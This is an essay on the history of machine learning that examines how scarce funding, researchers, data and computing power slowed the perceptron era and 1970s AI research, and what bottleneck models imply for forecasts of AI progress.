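# How scarce money, researchers and data slowed early machine learning, and what that implies for forecasts of AI progress

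## How shortages of money, people, data and computing power slow a field

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Its main rival for decades was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols using rules coded by a programmer. From the 1950s until about 2010, machine learning researchers were a small community with few funders, slow computers and tiny data sets, and they mostly remember progress as slow. Money, staff, data and computing power have since grown enormously, and progress has sped up. Some forecasters argue that progress was slow because these inputs were small, so it will be faster now that they are large. Judging that argument requires knowing how a shortage of inputs slows research and what else could have slowed it.

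### What a learning program needs

A program that reads handwritten digits takes a scanned digit as a 16 by 16 grid of grey values, 256 numbers in all, and must decide which of the ten digits it is. Rules for this are awkward to write because some people cross their sevens and some leave their fours open at the top.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, instead built a neural network, a program of simple connected units, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, squashed into a limited range. Ten output units stood for the ten digits, and the researchers wanted +1 from the right one and −1 from the other nine. For each training image, the computer ran the image through the network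 and compared the ten outputs with the correct answer. It then used back-propagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce that error. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, summarized the procedure in two lines on a slide: show the machine examples, and when the output is wrong, tweak the parameters.

The training examples were 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office and 2,549 printed digits, each labelled with its correct answer. The group held back another 2,707 digits for testing, because a program can score well on its training images by fitting quirks that don't appear in other images. The trained network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of the unseen ones. All the mistakes on unseen digits were on handwritten ones, so the error rate on unseen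 handwriting was about 4.6%. Success on unseen cases is called generalization (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). Having many examples helps a network generalize, because a great many settings of the weights will fit a handful of digits, and most of those settings misread new digits.

Limited computing power made training slow because the network had to process the same examples repeatedly. It went through the whole training set thirty times, which came to about 295,000 examples counting repeats, and each one sent signals through 98,442 connections. This required some 29 billion multiplications, not counting the calculations for correcting the weights. One training session took about three days on a Sun SPARCstation 1, a workstation of the day, so one machine could finish roughly 120 sessions a year.

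Those sessions also require researchers' judgment, because back-propagation doesn't determine how many units to use or how to connect them. Le Cun and colleagues let each unit in the first layer look at only a 5 by 5 patch of the image, and they made 576 units share a single set of 26 weights, reasoning that a detector for a pen stroke in one corner would be useful in another. This left only 2,578 independent numbers to learn. An earlier version had four times as many, and in work before that, some researchers in the group had chosen the weights of the first layers by hand. Each redesign took thought, and then days of machine time to test.

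At the same conference, Martin and Pittman reported in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* that they had trained networks on between 100 and 35,200 examples of digits from bank cheques. Varying the number of adjustable weights and biases from 18,560 to 142,103 had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas the size of the training set mattered a great deal. Sharing weights between units helped slightly, mostly when examples were few. They advised developers with limited resources to collect a large, representative sample before experimenting much with designs. The cheque digits may have made design look less important than it was, because the best network misread 4% of them and a human reader 3.4%, which left little room for a better design to improve accuracy. Even so, the two papers are consistent with each other, since good design compensates for missing examples and becomes less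 valuable as examples accumulate.

Martin and Pittman also compared their results with a theoretical estimate of how much data a network needs. For their largest networks, the estimate was roughly a million examples to get errors down to 10%, but about 5,000 were enough. A laboratory that trusted the theory would have overestimated the data it needed by a factor of about 200, so a shortage can be partly a mistake about how much is needed.

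### How shortages combine

Let R, C and D stand for researchers, computing power and data, each measured as a multiple of its present level, and let P stand for the rate of progress. One simple model multiplies the inputs, each raised to the power one third:

$$P = R^{1/3}\,C^{1/3}\,D^{1/3}$$

Halving one input cuts progress by about 21%, since the cube root of one half is about 0.79, and halving all three inputs halves progress. A laboratory that loses half its data can restore its earlier progress by doubling its researchers.

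The other model lets the scarcest input decide:

$$P = \min(R, C, D)$$

In this case, halving the data halves progress, and adding any number of researchers cannot make up for the loss. An input that limits progress in this way is called a bottleneck. The table shows progress as a percentage of its starting level, assuming the three inputs start in balance.

| Change in inputs | Product of inputs | Scarcest input decides |
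|---|---|---|
| One halved | 79% | 50% |
| Two halved | 63% | 50% |
| All three halved | 50% | 50% |
| One cut to a tenth | 46% | 10% |
| One doubled | 126% | 100% |
| All three doubled | 200% | 200% |

The second model also implies that some cuts are harmless if the inputs start out of balance. A group with ten times more images than its computer can process is not slowed by losing half of them.

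Real research has some of both, even in digit reading. Design partly replaced data, as the product model allows, but data and computing power had to grow together. If the Bell Laboratories group had received the 35,200 cheque digits and trained the same network on them for the same thirty passes, a session on their workstation would have taken about eleven days instead of three, and the group would have run about a quarter as many experiments in a year.

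Economists have a formula that contains both models as special cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as a function of computing power K and labour L:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the product model, and as σ falls towards zero it approaches the scarcest-input model. Above 1, growth in one input alone can raise effort without limit. With three equally weighted inputs and σ = 1/2, halving one input reduces progress by 25%, only slightly more than in the product model, but cutting it to a tenth reduces progress by 75%. Severe shortages are therefore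 much more useful than mild ones for judging which model is right.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which would make the two easy substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest current models that computing power could run, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the scarcer of the two limits progress. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the study had only 27 observations and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio the press had reported for one company in one year. It matters more that the same computing power allows fewer useful experiments as the models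 worth studying get bigger, which is why the estimates differ.

This 2026 paper treats labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data as separate inputs, any of which can run short on its own.

Equal exponents of one third are also a convenience. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI progress as the product of computing power, with an exponent of 0.2, and the number of researchers, with an exponent of 0.8. They took the exponents from the share of income that research organisations spend on payroll rather than fitting them to the record of AI progress. With these exponents, halving computing power reduces output by about 13%, and halving the number of researchers reduces it by about 43%. But multiplying the inputs together is also an assumption. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses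 the same form and notes that it assumes computing power can replace scientists to a substantial degree.

### What money does to the other three

Money pays for researchers, machines, and collecting and labelling examples, so a shortage of money also limited people, computing power and data. In the digit project, AT&T paid the researchers. The Postal Service supplied the images, and its contractors had already done the hard work of finding the zip code on each envelope and cutting it into single digits. A university group without such support would have had to pay for that work or do it itself.

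If a budget falls by half and prices don't change, researchers, computers and data all fall by half, and progress halves under both models. Someone who knows only the budgets and the results therefore cannot tell whether the field had a bottleneck. The informative cases are those in which only one input changed.

Money buys some resources faster than others. A grant can pay for data labelling within months, but training a researcher takes years, and no grant can buy a computer that nobody has built yet. Douglas and Verstyuk find that computing capacity in the United States grew almost entirely because prices fell, with only modest growth in spending, so a group on a flat budget could still get better machines.

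Funding also depends on results. A group with slow machines and little data produces weak demonstrations, which give funders less reason to pay for better machines. This loop can turn a temporary shortage into a lasting one, and neither model includes it.

### Slow compared with what?

Whether early machine learning progressed slowly depends on the comparison and on the measure of output. The early decades look slow next to the years after 2012, but by then the field had far more of every input. They also look slow against what early researchers promised, though those promises may have been rash. Progress per researcher or per dollar might not look slow at all. Douglas and Verstyuk report that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period they studied, while their index of results on benchmarks (fixed data sets and scoring rules for comparing methods) doubled every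 2.5 to 3 years. The index covers only recent years, which accounts for part of the difference.

One explanation for machine learning's slow decades is that the field had too little money, data and computing power, and too few researchers. In a 2019 talk, LeCun called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". Hardt and Recht find nearly all the ingredients of present-day learning from labelled examples in work from the 1960s, which suggests that the field lacked something other than ideas. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the later revival of neural networks to a Princeton team that was assembling 14 million images and hardly thinking about neural networks. The best support for this explanation would be an old method that succeeds, unchanged, once it gets more data or a faster machine. Evidence that subjects with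 funded shared data advanced faster than similar subjects without it would also help.

Progress may instead have been slow because researchers pursued the wrong ideas, or because the problem was hard. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, says that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and about a decade ago discovered that training them was easier and worked better. This is weak evidence for wrong ideas, because training also became affordable on a large scale about a decade ago. Stronger evidence would be an idea that nobody had at the time, that would have worked on the old machines, and that greatly improved performance when someone found it. Old methods that still fail with modern data and computers would also support this explanation. If the problem was hard, well-funded groups should have stalled alongside poorly funded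 ones, whatever approach they took.

The remaining possibility is that progress was reasonable for the effort spent. Douglas and Verstyuk provide some support for this, because the AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest that they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out from their curve. But the test is weak. Their data have only one point per decade before 2000, so six bad years can fall between two points. Their input figures also assume that AI received a constant share of US computing investment and computer-related jobs, so they would not show a cut that hit AI alone. Annual counts of AI researchers and AI budgets would make a better test. If progress relative to those inputs stayed about level across decades and was similar to that of other sciences, the amount of effort would be enough to explain the slow progress. Forecasts that count researcher-years instead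 of calendar years depend on a similar relation between effort and progress.

The claim that inputs were too small is easily confused with the claim that progress was reasonable for the effort, since both make results depend on resources. They differ on how much one researcher could achieve in a year. If a bottleneck held the field back, a researcher in 1975 achieved less per year than an equally able one in 2015, because the machine or data needed to make the work productive did not exist. If progress was proportionate to effort, the two achieved about the same per year, and the difference was that fewer people were at work in 1975.

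It is hard to tell whether wrong ideas or shortages slowed a field, because shortages can lead researchers to wrong ideas. A method that needs a million examples looks like a bad idea to anyone who has only a thousand, and a few dozen researchers whose experiments each take three days can take a long time to discover a mistake.

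## 1957 to 1969: the perceptron, its few patrons and its tiny data sets

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, developed the perceptron in 1957. This neural network had one layer of adjustable weights and learned from labelled examples to sort images into classes. Hardt and Recht think that work on neural networks was slowing by then and might have tapered off without the perceptron. Yet by 1966 two of the three main US groups building such machines had moved on to other work.

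In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed these events from project reports and from interviews with the researchers and the officials who funded them. He travelled to the United States for interviews in 1989, more than twenty years after the events. Neural networks were fashionable again by then, so people on both sides had reasons to remember their own roles favourably.

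### The learning rule and the machine

The smallest useful perceptron has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, and it outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold θ:

$$w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 \geq \theta$$

Otherwise it outputs 0. To train it, the experimenter presents a pattern and compares the output with the correct answer. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, every weight whose input was on goes up by a fixed step, and the threshold goes down by the same step. If it gave 1 and should have given 0, those weights go down and the threshold goes up. Weights whose inputs were off don't change, because they didn't contribute to the mistake.

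A unit with two inputs can learn to output 1 whenever at least one input is on. Both weights start at 0, the threshold starts at 1, and the step is 1. Training cycles through the patterns (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the unit makes four mistakes before it gets them all right.

| Mistake | Inputs | Output | Correct answer | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
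| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights performs the task, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said that he had not believed the claim at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not establish whether suitable weights exist, and for a realistic task researchers generally had to find that out by experiment.

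Rosenblatt's group built the rule into a machine, the Mark I, in the late 1950s. It had a sensor of 400 photocells in a 20 by 20 grid, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit read up to 40 photocells through fixed wires, which the builders connected at random, partly because Rosenblatt thought the fine wiring of the brain was random too. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs could change. Olazaran puts the number of adjustable weights at 512, about a fifth of the number of independent parameters in the Bell Laboratories digit reader of 1989.

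Each weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, turned by a small motor. The machine filled a room. Rosenblatt described the motors and the wiring panel as "intolerable solutions for very large systems", and he toured research centres looking for engineers who could make something smaller.

Two other groups found ways to do so. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff stored each weight in a "memistor", a resistor about a centimetre long whose resistance they changed by electroplating. Their single unit, the adaline, fitted in a small suitcase, and their largest machine, the Madaline, had 1,000 weights. At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organization nearby, Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain used magnetic cores. Their machine, Minos, had 100 inputs, each connected to 66 units, for a total of 6,600 adjustable weights.

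A programmable computer would have made all this engineering unnecessary, since it can hold a weight as a number in memory. Rosen said his group had no computer when it began and had to build "from scratch all the bits and pieces". SRI's first computer for simulating its network arrived in June 1964, when the project had about a year and a half left. The shortage of computing power therefore slowed these groups' work and used up their researchers' time.

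### Why one layer was too few and nobody could train two

If the unit in the example above must instead output 0 when both inputs are on, the task becomes exclusive-or, and no choice of weights performs it. Each input alone must reach the threshold, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and must be below the threshold, so θ is positive. But with both inputs on, the total w₁ + w₂ is then at least 2θ, which is above the threshold, so the unit outputs 1 instead of 0. On a graph of the four input patterns, no straight line separates those that need a 1 from those that need a 0.

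Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. The extra unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. If the direct weights are both 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, either input alone gives a total of 1, and both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Researchers knew this years before Minsky's book on the subject. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single layers. He noted that the share of logical functions a single layer can compute approaches zero as inputs are added, and that several layers can compute any of them.

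It was hard to find the weights automatically. Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for each unit that it adjusts, and the experimenter knows the correct answer for the output unit but not for the unit in the middle. Researchers couldn't easily discover it by nudging a weight and watching the result either, because a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 usually gives the same output after a small nudge.

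Widrow's group partly solved the problem. In the Madaline, several adalines voted and the majority decided. If the majority was wrong, the trainer adjusted whichever of the adalines that had voted wrongly was closest to changing its vote, and repeated this as necessary. This worked because the researchers knew in advance how the second layer combined the votes. When they made the second layer adjustable too, they had only a rule of thumb, which was to try to fix the error in the first layer and adjust the second if that failed. Widrow reported success in 1962 with a network of three adalines feeding a fourth, and his group went on to test larger ones. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general method. At SRI, Nils Nilsson worked on the same problem and wrote in 1965 that no efficient training procedure existed. Rosenblatt had listed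 it as unsolved in 1962.

Rosenblatt also listed other problems. The perceptron classified images by how much they overlapped on the sensor, so it could treat a square on the left and the same square on the right as unrelated. It also had no good way to separate an object from its background. Rosenblatt called this separation problem and the recognition of spatial relations, such as one shape being inside another, the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. It is not clear that a rule for training several layers would have solved either.

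### Experiments on a few dozen examples

The data sets were small even by the standards of the machines. In one of the main tests of Minos, the SRI group used 75 slides of military map symbols, with five examples of each of 15 symbols. The machine was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the slide projector broke and the group stopped training. The group had measured performance only on the training slides.

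Widrow's group had found that an adaline can store, on average, about twice as many random patterns as it has weights. By that estimate, a single Minos unit with 100 weights could memorize about 200 arbitrary patterns. So Minos probably had enough weights for 75 slides, and the remaining errors more likely came from the hardware or unfinished training. A perfect score would have proved little, since the machine could have memorized the slides.

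Researchers also had trouble comparing machines. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) describes this as one of two crises in pattern recognition by the 1960s. Laboratories had built character readers using different methods, devices and data, and could not tell which reader was better. Some early tasks were also very narrow. In 1955, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, chose to work on telling the letter A from O.

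Bill Highleyman's collection of hand-printed characters was an early attempt at a shared data set, which let researchers test different methods on the same images. It proved too small to compare them reliably. Suppose one machine misreads 30% of characters in the long run and another misreads 35%. If each is tested on a separate set of 100 characters, chance alone typically shifts the difference between their scores by six or seven percentage points, which is more than the real difference. Detecting a five-point gap reliably takes about 700 test characters per machine, in addition to the characters used for training.

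Highleyman's collection did not lead researchers to test routinely on shared data. Hardt and Recht date the use of data sets as benchmarks to the 1980s. Their textbook has a whole chapter on data sets, yet they thank a colleague for pointing them to Highleyman's.

### Who paid, and how much

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the perceptron. In July 1958, ONR and Rosenblatt presented the project at a press conference in Washington, where Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. After 30 or 40 examples, the program had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their existence. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant, defended the publicity to Olazaran, saying that a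 government office has to show results to keep its support. Rosenblatt complained about the press coverage, but other researchers held it against him.

Accounts of the sums conflict. Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, recalled that the office had funds of about $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s. He said ARPA, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" until a few years earlier.

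Denicoff was speaking of one office's usual grants, while O'Brien may have been adding up everything Rosenblatt received, including money for experiments on memory in rats. But Yovits believed that ONR was Rosenblatt's main source of support and perhaps his only one, which makes O'Brien's figure hard to reconcile with Denicoff's. A eulogy is also an unreliable source for financial figures. All three men agreed that Rosenblatt ended up short of money.

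SRI's work began with a small ONR contract. In 1960 Rosen obtained a much larger one from the US Army's electronics command, and the Army renewed it until January 1966. Symbolic AI had a richer patron in ARPA. James Fleck, a historian of the field whom Olazaran quotes, estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of all American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated the money, and the computers it bought, at a few centres, chiefly the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford. If Denicoff's figures are right, a single large ARPA project could cost twenty times as much as an ONR grant.

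Two funding officials, Yovits and Denicoff, doubted that a larger grant would have helped Rosenblatt. Yovits thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the components of the time. Denicoff said it was too easy to conclude that more money would have brought more progress, because any funding programme gets 80% or 90% of its results in the first few years and progress is then slow and difficult. Their opinions deserve less weight because their own office did not make the grants in question. Still, Yovits had backed Rosenblatt early and had no obvious reason to belittle him.

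Politics may also have mattered. Yovits said Rosenblatt never obtained a security clearance, because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. ONR worked with him anyway. By the late 1960s military agencies were asking for practical returns. O'Brien blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's last grants on the Mansfield amendment, which tied defence research money to military needs.

### How many people there were, and where they went

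Olazaran counts three main projects, Rosenblatt's, Widrow's and SRI's, and names about 25 people who worked on them. If all of them had worked full time from 1958 to 1966, they would have put in about 200 researcher-years. Several joined late or left early, so their actual total was lower, but it leaves out the work of technicians and students he doesn't name.

Others remembered a far bigger field. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wrote in 1969 that there had been "perhaps as many as a hundred groups, large and small", and Minsky later told Olazaran that there were "maybe thousands of projects". These are impressions, and the larger figures would include groups that only tried out a perceptron for a few months. Lack of people would be a weak explanation for the failure to train several layers if a hundred groups had worked seriously on the problem, but it is a much better one if only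 three did.

Widrow's group left neural networks because its methods worked better in other fields. A single adaline without its threshold made a good adaptive filter, a device that adjusts itself to remove interference from a signal. Widrow used it in antennas, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same training rule to clean up signals on telephone lines. Widrow told Olazaran that he stopped working on neural networks because he had not succeeded with several layers. Hoff left for industry, where he won credit for inventing the microprocessor.

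As their Army money ran out in the mid-1960s, the SRI researchers switched to symbolic AI. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP, and they proposed a mobile robot, later called Shakey. Rosen said that it took up to two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons. ARPA then supported the robot for six or seven years. After changing its subject, much the same team thus got from ARPA the kind of long support that Rosenblatt never got for perceptrons. This is good evidence that funders' preferences steered researchers, but these researchers had also lost confidence in their old subject. Nilsson remembered thinking that they had gone "pretty much as far as we could go".

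Rosenblatt carried on. In his last years he was assembling Tobermory, a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak and was named after a talking cat in a short story. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

### The dispute over "Perceptrons"

Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their results were more general than in the popular story, where they proved that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or and research stopped. A perceptron like the Mark I can compute exclusive-or for two points on its sensor if some association unit happens to receive input from both. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the image a single association unit must receive input from. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of points that feed into any one unit.

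They proved that the machine cannot decide whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the entire image. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece requires units that take input from more points as the image grows. On a 100 by 100 sensor, some units would need input from many hundreds of points. Such a machine loses its main attraction, which was that it combined many small, simple observations.

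For units that each cover only a small circular patch, the proof is short. It uses a two-piece figure too long for any unit to cover both ends. One change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. The perceptron's total must be below the threshold for the original figure, and each change alone must raise it past the threshold. Since no unit covers both ends, making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

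Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer solves the problem easily. It marks one dark point, then its dark neighbours, then their dark neighbours, and so on, then checks whether any dark point is left unmarked.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970. He pointed out that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and can't easily see which of the two spiral patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is in one piece. Since Rosenblatt was modelling human perception, a machine that failed at these tasks might be on the right track. Block also objected that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the single layer as a first step. Widrow similarly complained that his own networks were already more complicated than those in the book.

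Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and acknowledged that someone might still discover a powerful learning theorem. The question of multilayer networks mattered most for the field's future, but they had little more evidence on it than the people they were criticizing.

Olazaran's account centers on that gap between what Minsky and Papert proved and what readers concluded. He argues that nothing in the mathematics required anyone to abandon neural networks as a whole, and that a contest for money, computers and recruits decided the outcome. The participants' own statements are good evidence for this. Minsky said that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" when he and Papert took up the subject. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some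 hostility" behind the work, and that part of their motive was to stop funding and effort from being wasted. By the time of that work, ARPA had settled on symbolic AI, whose leaders benefited from the belief that no serious alternative existed.

Olazaran returned to the subject in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), arguing that the accepted reading of the debate grew out of the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own way of allocating resources and authority. Papert objected to the accepted story for his own reasons. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), he wrote that it had given him a part in "a romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale.

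*Perceptrons* can't have driven Widrow's group or SRI out of the field, because both had left about three years before it appeared. Minsky's criticisms had circulated earlier, in a 1961 article and in public arguments with Rosenblatt, and Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". But Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson said they had stopped because of a technical problem they couldn't solve. Widrow's 1989 testimony is unusually credible because he had good reason to blame Minsky but blamed his own lack of success instead.

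Olazaran's method also makes it hard for him to give such testimony its full weight. He starts from the principle that technical superiority is a result of settling a scientific controversy, so it cannot be the cause of the settlement. He therefore cannot conclude that neural networks lost because they didn't work well enough, whatever his interviewees said. His evidence better fits a less sweeping account, in which the technical obstacle drove out the two Stanford-area groups and the contest over funding made it unlikely that anyone would replace them.

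That leaves open whether the obstacle was a missing idea or another effect of scarcity. For the exclusive-or network, it was a missing idea. The network has only five weights and two thresholds, so almost any computer of the 1960s could have trained it if someone had known how. Back-propagation, the rule that eventually filled this gap, came into wide use only in the 1980s. But reading handwriting also took far more computing and data. The digit reader of 1989 needed 29 billion multiplications, not counting weight corrections, and a computer doing 10,000 a second would have taken about 34 days without a break. The SRI group would also have needed thousands of labelled digits, and it had 75 slides. A researcher who found the rule in 1965 could have answered the exclusive-or objection within days, but would probably have waited many years for the machines and data to read handwriting with it.

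## 1966 to 1990: budgets fell, membership grew and computers stayed slow

When SRI's neural network contract ran out in January 1966, funders were starting to doubt other parts of AI. Within ten years, US agencies had stopped funding nearly all research on machine translation, Britain's Science Research Council had turned against the country's main AI laboratory, and Congress had restricted what ARPA could support. These decisions mostly affected symbolic AI, since neural network research had few grants left to lose, but researchers in both areas depended on the same few funders and the same scarce computers. The cuts became the standard evidence for an AI winter in the 1970s.

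### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for computer programs to translate Russian documents into English. Researchers compiled the dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. In April 1964 the agencies' joint group appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the work. The committee reported in November 1966.

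In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) reports that the committee decided at the outset that scientific interest alone could not justify spending on machine translation, so it asked only whether machines would give the government cheaper or better translations. It found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation, so paying a translator was cheaper once a document had more than 20 readers. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

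In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (1966), the advisory committee ALPAC estimated that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation research over ten years, more than it spent on translation itself in a year. Hutchins thinks the figure is too high. It includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself and nearly $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that even then people did not consider directly related to machine translation. It also includes $11.9 million in lump sums from the armed services, and perhaps two thirds of the Air Force's share went on developing computer equipment. He estimates that machine translation research in the United States received $12 million to $13 million, or a little over $1 million a year.

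Most of that money disappeared gradually, and only partly because of ALPAC. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, before the report appeared. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins nevertheless blames the report for ending substantial US funding for about twenty years and making an interest in the subject "almost shameful".

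Whether the cut did much harm depends on what the researchers could have done with the money. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, wrote that ALPAC's verdict was not strictly justified, because scientists at two laboratories with working systems preferred machine translation when they had the choice. Yet he called the cut timely, since the existing programs had largely exhausted what was then possible. He was arguing for new research, so he had little reason to play down what the existing programs could do. Pierce, who chaired the committee that people remember for the cut, urged the National Science Foundation in a covering letter to support language research on a fairly large scale, because work with "miniature models of language" had proved deceptive. A 1954 demonstration had produced more readable sentences than the full systems did ten years later, but only because its builders had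 chosen the sentences. Pierce thought the real problems appeared only with a big enough grammar, dictionary and body of text.

### Edinburgh and ARPA

The British funding cut was narrower than is often claimed. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the Science Research Council commissioned a report from the applied mathematician James Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. In the 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but objected to ambitious projects that claimed to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Haigh gives no figure for the British loss and finds it unclear whether the report had any broad international effect, though popular histories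 blame Lighthill for a collapse in British funding and for making funders abroad more sceptical.

ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. It funded groups it already knew, without requiring formal competition or specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT large grants, returned there to run a project that ARPA was funding, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. This funding let researchers follow their curiosity for years, but it also left a few laboratories dependent on one agency's goodwill.

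According to Haigh, Congress prohibited ARPA in 1973 from funding work that did not directly relate to military needs. Such restrictions must have begun earlier, since Richard O'Brien blamed the Mansfield amendment for grants that Rosenblatt had lost before his death in 1971. The National Science Foundation gradually took on more of the responsibility for basic research, and ARPA, renamed DARPA, attached more conditions to its money. Haigh gives no total for this change either, so translation is the only one of the three cuts with a dollar figure, and that figure is what the government had spent before the cut.

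### More members, less money each

Haigh doubts that the years from 1974 to 1980 should be called a winter. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst five years, it had 3,500. Its growth sped up slightly, from about 19% a year to about 23%. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977.

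SIGART's membership is a fair measure of how many people took an interest in AI, since people joined for its news and research abstracts. A falling count would have been strong evidence for a winter. But the count includes students, programmers and academics in other fields, and it does not distinguish full-time researchers from casual readers of the bulletin. The bulletin later described American AI as a few conspicuous centres, many small groups and scattered people elsewhere who thought AI might be useful to them. Membership also rose partly because computer science was expanding. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in a year around 1970 and 15,121 ten years later, a sixfold rise. SIGART grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978, so AI may have done little more than hold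 its share of a growing profession.

Membership figures also don't measure funding. If total funding had stayed flat from 1973 to 1978 while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART's membership, money per researcher would have fallen by about 65%. Researchers at MIT and Stanford could then truthfully remember a decade of hardship even though the field was growing. Haigh similarly notes that the people who lost the generous ARPA grants were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches.

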